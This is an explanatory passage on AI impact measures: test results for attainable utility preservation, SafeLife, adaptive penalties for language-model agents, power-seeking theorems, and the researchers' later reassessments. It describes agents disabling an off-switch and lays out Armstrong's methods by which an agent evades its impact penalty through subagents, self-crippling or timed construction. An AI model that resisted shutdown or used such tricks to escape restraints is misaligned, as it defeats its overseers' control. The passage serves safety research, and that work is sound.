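An episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and causing the side effect deducted 2 points from a score the agent never saw. In the off-switch world, the agent could complete the task only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task undone. The unpenalized agent and the one-step version of AUP learned by trial and error. The other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

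| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
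| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues conclude that design choices explain relative reachability's two failures. They tested the 2018 version, which penalizes only decreases and uses an inaction baseline. AUP also fails the off-switch test if it penalizes only decreases, and it fails the vase test with an inaction baseline because the agent rescues the vase and then undoes the rescue. The two failures therefore don't show that attainable utility is the better quantity to measure. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on absolute change.

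Krakovna's group found support for this in its own off-switch experiment. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases in reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty the group tried, whereas Turner's starting-state agent disabled it. Different penalty weights may explain the conflicting results, since Krakovna's group searched for the best weight for each penalty, and Turner's agent also left the switch alone once λ was above 1.

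Two of their remarks weaken the case for penalizing gains. The pattern did not hold in another test world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the result depends on how the simulation represents shutdown. They also warn that a penalty on all differences can discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

### SafeLife

Researchers next needed to test whether AUP would work in a world too large for a table of Q-values. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) had introduced a suitable test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns nearby don't affect its reward, but they are often fragile, so one careless move can set off a chain of changes. The side-effect score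 compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that designers must not use this score in training, because an agent that loses points for disturbing green cells learns nothing about side effects in general.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the Q-values for this reward over a million steps. The agent then trained on its task while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. For comparison, an agent with no penalty was trained using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

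On the easiest task, the AUP agent caused 27.8% of the PPO agent's side effects. On a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of them and earned 111% of the PPO agent's reward. With more green cells on the board, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward than the PPO agent, and on the task of removing red cells it caused three quarters of the side effects. On those last two tasks, a crude penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP did but also earned less reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

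These were good results for 2020, in a world with billions of states, but Turner and colleagues could not fully explain them. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of what had happened in the gridworlds. As they raised the final λ well above 0.1, the agent eventually stopped moving. They tested the agents on the training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels in training. They also note that the penalty shapes only what the agent learns, so it can still make serious mistakes while learning.

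On his website, turntrout, Turner later added a warning to his account of these experiments. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, because rewards work by changing the agent during training. We can use the AUP formula to work out what an agent that maximises R_AUP would do, but an agent trained on that reward may have learned habits that merely scored well on the training levels.

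### Adjusting the weight for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually don't have Q-values for a set of auxiliary goals, so a penalty has to take another form. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents that shared a code repository and did each other favours without the required review. Their penalty was a warning in the agents' instructions that they would lose points whenever another team's tests failed. On tasks where the obvious favour would break something, the warning cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also cooperated less, doing favours on 70.5% of tasks instead of 77.5%.

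Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of AUP but replace the Q-values with scores from several evaluators. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that gives an action a number. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

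where U is the agent's own rating of the action, q_i is the score from evaluator i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action such as doing nothing. The evaluators don't have to agree about what is good, as long as their scores change when an action is risky. The absolute value has a stranger effect here than in AUP, because an action that the evaluators like much better than the baseline incurs a penalty too.

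The weight λ now changes at every step. The designers choose a target α for the average loss, where a loss is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad an outcome was. After each action the agent observes the loss ℓ_t and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a step without loss lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps cancel one full loss. This balance leads to a guarantee. If the baseline action never causes a loss and the evaluators always score other actions differently from it, then above some weight λ̄ the agent always chooses the baseline. The weight can therefore never climb more than one update past λ̄. Adding up all the updates then gives a limit on the average loss:

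$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t} \ell_k \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as the agent runs longer. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an opponent to cause trouble.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical choices such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps:

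| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates were close to their targets. In the first game, the agent lost no reward at the 15% target, but in the second it lost about a fifth of its reward even at that target. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 also determined what counted as a violation, so the figures depend on that model's classifications.

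A gridworld experiment compared an agent that adjusts λ with an ordinary AUP agent whose λ was fixed at 0.2. The agents crossed a field where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, the adjusting agent did less harm, scoring 61 against 88. In winter it did more harm, 55 against 19, but explored nearly twice as much of the field. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off. It results from aiming at a rate of harm, since an agent below its target rate becomes less cautious until it reaches the target.

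That is a poor fit for disasters. Over 1,000 steps, a 5% target allows about 50 full losses, and the limit on the average still holds if one of them is irreversible. The weight λ rises only after somebody has observed a loss. With the settings above, 200 steps in a row without a loss would lower λ by 1, more than its average peak in either game. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and see it as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

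## Whether such penalties stop an agent from gaining power

Of the three proposals, only attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for becoming more capable, so the case that an impact penalty can keep an agent from gaining power rests mainly on AUP. Turner made this case in a series of posts completed in 2020. He argued that an AI with a badly chosen goal usually becomes dangerous because it can do better at that goal by taking resources and control away from people, not because it wants destruction for its own sake. He called this the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that goals that conflict with ours tend to lead to catastrophe because they reward gaining power.

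If the conjecture is true, designers can prevent catastrophe without describing human values. An agent that makes paperclips but loses points for gaining power might make its production line a little more efficient, but it would have no reason to copy itself or build factories everywhere. The conjecture allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to hurt people. It also assumes that people who keep control of the future can still make it go well. Turner thought the conjecture had a 70% chance of being true and that, if it was, the idea of penalizing power had an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe. But he thought there was only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

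Krakovna was not convinced, because an AI could cause a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war without seeking power. In her example, an AI in a biology lab earns reward by designing new viruses and carelessly lets one escape. The escape could kill most people on Earth, but it doesn't help the AI design more viruses. A penalty on the AI's ability to earn reward would therefore discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic. Even if Turner's conjecture is true, it offers little protection against accidents, because it concerns why a catastrophic plan would be best for an agent's goal.

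### A definition of power

To make the argument precise, Turner needed a definition of power. He settled on an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is a distribution over possible reward functions, and V*_R(s) is the value of state s to an agent that pursues R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets that reward no matter what it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so power lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

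Suppose an agent at a fork can go left into a dead end, or right into a hall that leads to three other dead ends. It stays forever in whichever dead end it enters, and each goal gives every place a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent's power is 0.5 in the left dead end, the average of one random reward, and 0.75 in the hall, the average of the best of three. If the agent is patient enough to ignore the reward for passing through the hall, going right is best for three quarters of goals, because each of the four dead ends is equally likely to have the highest reward and three of them are on the right.

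*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Turner and four co-authors, proves more general results of this kind. The proofs rely on symmetry. If a goal favours the left dead end, swapping that dead end's reward with the reward of one on the right produces a goal that favours going right. Each goal that favours going left has three such swaps. Turner used Pac-Man as an example on AXRP. If a ghost eats Pac-Man now, only one ending is possible, while staying alive leaves many endings possible, so most goals favour staying alive.

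These tendencies have exceptions. Someone who could teleport everywhere on Earth except one place would gain a little power by upgrading the teleporter, but for most goals the upgrade would waste time. If every game of Pac-Man ended on the same screen, an agent that cared only about its long-run average reward would have no general preference for staying alive. The theorems also assume that the agent chooses perfectly and sees the full state of the world. Turner told AXRP that, for these reasons, the paper alone should not greatly change anyone's view of the real risk from AI.

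### Penalizing an agent for getting better at its own goal

The original AUP penalty uses an agent's scores on auxiliary goals as a stand-in for its power, so a clever agent might gain power without changing those scores. Turner imagined an agent that builds a machine to watch its behaviour. If the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the machine holds it to its original score. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes over everything else.

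His proposed solution was to use the agent's own reward function R in place of the auxiliary goals. An agent seeks power in order to earn more of its own reward, so a penalty on that ability should remove the motive. After several adjustments, the penalty became

$$\lambda\, \frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\; 0\right)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where s_a is the state that follows action a, s_∅ is the state that follows a no-op, and V_R is again the value of a state under R. The top line counts only increases in future earning ability, and ignores the reward for the action itself. The bottom line is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

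For example, suppose a robot earns 10 points per step by making paperclips. With a discount of 0.9, its future is worth 100 points. It can make paperclips now, or spend this step accepting a one-time offer of a second machine, which would double its future to 200. Making paperclips leaves its future at 100, as a no-op would, so the penalty is zero. Accepting the machine adds 100 points. The penalty divides this by 90, the value of a no-op followed by the robot's best plan, and multiplies by λ, which gives about 1.1λ. Before the penalty, accepting is worth 180 points after discounting and making paperclips is worth 100, so the robot declines the machine only if λ is above 72. The threshold is this high because the robot incurs the penalty once but benefits from the machine forever.

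Turner tried this version on the off-switch gridworld, where the agent left the switch alone for any λ above 0.125. Krakovna objected that one small test was too little evidence, and that the new penalty had lost AUP's ability to prevent ordinary side effects. A broken vase doesn't matter to an agent whose reward has nothing to do with vases. She also suspected that as designers lowered λ, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to pursuing its reward without restraint.

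Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power-seeking paper, doubted that the underlying idea made sense, asking how an agent could work towards a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner replied that a manager can tell someone to make many paperclips this month without upgrading the machines. Shah then asked whether that person could repair a broken machine, buy better steel or make the staff work longer hours. Turner thought these were good questions and still felt the idea had some merit, but he didn't have an answer.

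### Armstrong's subagents

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong pointed out that an agent can lower AUP's penalty without hindering its real goal, either by restricting what it could do in future or by leaving the work to a subagent. This works because the penalty compares Q_i(s, a) with Q_i(s, ∅), and both values are calculated as if the agent will go on to pursue the auxiliary goal, which it never does.

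In his example, an agent in a gridworld earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, and the agent can build a second robot from parts nearby.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent can escape the penalty entirely. When the agent does nothing, its action a is the same as the no-op ∅, so the penalty is zero whatever else is happening in the world. An agent that builds a subagent and then stays idle forever can therefore incur a penalty only during construction. Armstrong's agent avoids that too, by programming the subagent to do nothing for two turns after it is switched on and then act freely. Throughout construction, the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change.

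Inaction rollouts make this trick harder. They simulate an idle agent, and the real agent is idle too, so the subagent can't behave well only in the simulation. In effect, the agent faces an inaction baseline, under which it matters whether the penalty counts gains or losses.

Suppose pressing the red button is worth 1 point, the discount is 0.9 per step and the agent starts eight steps away, so its attainable utility is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A short corridor to the blue button passes one step from the red button, where the agent's attainable utility would be 0.9. A penalty on gains would be 0.47 there, which could make a long detour worthwhile. But a subagent can take the short corridor without any penalty, because the agent itself is still eight steps from the red button. This works only if the agent can't give the subagent orders, because being able to order it to press the red button would raise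 the agent's own attainable utility.

The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat, since it would apply if the subagent were going to press the red button. It stops the subagent from changing what the auxiliary goals measure, but not from gaining the ability to do so. Armstrong compares this weaker restriction to twenty billion questions, the measure that tracks variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

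A penalty on losses is harder to avoid. Suppose there is only one set of legs, and the agent has to give them up for the subagent to walk. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls from 0.43 to 0 and it incurs a penalty. It could instead build a subagent that obeys its orders, but then it can still get the button pressed.

Armstrong therefore thinks that subagents damage AUP more than they damage relative reachability. They mostly defeat AUP's purpose, which was to limit the agent's power, while relative reachability still does what it was meant to do, which is to keep the agent able to reach many states. But this doesn't help to limit power, because relative reachability never penalized gains.

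Penalizing both gains and losses gives the agent more conditions to meet, but Armstrong expects a clever agent to meet them. If the auxiliary goal is to hold a lot of cash, someone can keep their cash low by spending it and still buy things with a bank card. Designers can't solve the problem just by counting a subagent's abilities as the agent's own, because they would need to define a subagent. They would have to decide, for example, whether a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button counts as one. The agent could also do without a helper by locking its own steering, so that it walks past the red button unable to turn and press it.

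### Turner's replies

Turner hoped that using the agent's own reward would rule out these tricks. To keep the penalty at zero, a subagent would have to stop the agent from becoming better at earning R, which seems to defeat the purpose of building the subagent. One commenter replied that the subagent could cripple the agent, so that none of the agent's actions made any difference, and then pursue R without restriction.

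The agent might still be penalized while building the subagent, but Armstrong described a way to avoid this, which Turner credits to a commenter, Ofer. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work at once if construction finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so there is no difference to penalize.

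Turner replied that critics had declared AUP doomed before, and the problem had usually turned out to be a design choice he could fix. Armstrong answered that people had also proposed many impact measures before, and he had usually found a way to break them, though he said he was surprised that the penalty on losses had survived. We can't tell from either track record whether a formula exists that an agent can't evade by limiting itself. Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution, and by the time of his AXRP interview he leaned towards thinking that none would be found for agents that maximise a utility function.

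The objection matters less for an agent that can't plan or carry out such a scheme. Turner put a 65% probability on some version of AUP solving the side-effect problem for agents below human level, across a very wide range of real tasks. That would be useful, but the conjecture is about agents capable enough to take control from people, which are also the most likely to find the loopholes.

### Whether a measure can ignore human values

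More generally, Shah doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. If people cared enormously about never losing to a machine at the board game Go, building DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been the same as in our world. A measure that ignores values has to treat the two cases alike, so it either permits the catastrophe or forbids a harmless program.

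Turner answered that human values aren't that delicate. If people still have energy, resources and time, they can usually build a good future even after something goes wrong, and losing a game of Go would not prevent that. On this view, a measure doesn't have to prevent every imaginable catastrophe, only those that take away people's ability to recover. This is a reasonable answer to the Go example, but it still depends on what people value.

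Krakovna shared Shah's doubt and told AXRP about an example of Armstrong's in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people might mind if it is special in some way, and the robot can't tell which kind it is from the size of the splash.

But she thought a measure didn't have to be neutral, only easier to design than a system that learns human values in general. Some information about people's preferences may be available without asking anyone. For example, if a room is full of intact vases, people have probably been taking care not to break them. One existing method infers preferences from the starting state in this way. She also thought keeping the impact penalty separate would make the agent's reward function easier to understand, though she wasn't certain that learning the penalty would be easier than learning values.

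### Doubts about usefulness

Even a perfect impact measure might not help much. In 2019, Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about impact measures. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who had recommended him for a grant to support the way he did research, but thought this line of work "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the main problems of alignment.

Turner himself listed several reasons for pessimism. A penalty takes time to implement and makes an AI less useful, so competitors have an incentive to weaken or drop it. If many groups can build powerful AI, the first to set the penalty too low may cause a disaster, even if every other group has avoided one. Two years later, he said on AXRP that he expected somebody to allow too much impact even if the measure itself was right.

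Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had questioned whether low impact was the right goal. He expected people to need AI to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage a world that was changing ever faster. All of these are large effects, and it isn't clear that a bad outcome would involve more impact than a good one. He thought low impact made most sense if everyone had agreed not to transform the world and mainly feared doing so by accident, a situation he considered unlikely. Penalties on individual agents also wouldn't stop many small changes from adding up to a bad outcome, which is similar to the problem of many low-impact AIs that Armstrong and Levinstein left open.

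### How the researchers changed their minds

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), asks whether we can build capable agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, without fully solving alignment. In a retrospective on his doctorate that year, he called AUP "pointless" for aligning AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, though he was still pleased that it produced cautious behaviour in complicated worlds. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier, and suspected he had kept hoping they could work because he had nothing better.

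In a comment on his retrospective, Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion about concepts, and said she too had moved on. But she disagreed about the power-seeking theorems. She had often sent them to colleagues at DeepMind, because a formal paper explained the danger to machine-learning researchers better than the older informal arguments did.

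By October 2024, Turner was proud of the theorems' mathematics but sometimes imagined retracting the 2021 paper, because it might mislead people into thinking they can predict what trained agents will do from optimal policies. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to both the 2021 paper and an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Any weakness in the theorems also weakens the support for the catastrophic convergence conjecture, though Turner had always based it partly on informal arguments.

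Turner also wrote in October 2024 that low-impact work "has not yet mattered" for AGI. He had expected agents to learn mainly through reinforcement in simulated worlds, but AI had learned language and human concepts instead. He argued that a robot run by a language model would be unlikely to smash vases to clean a room faster, since it would understand what its owner wanted. If it broke one, it would more likely have misjudged the effects of its movements. He thought AUP might one day help language-model agents check with people before doing anything drastic, but that perhaps users could just ask them to.

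This is a good argument against worrying that an agent will take a request too literally. It is a weaker argument against worrying that an agent will seek power, because an agent can understand exactly what its owner wants and still find that more money, access or computing power would help it succeed. Asking such an agent to check first works only if it does so even when checking would hinder its task.
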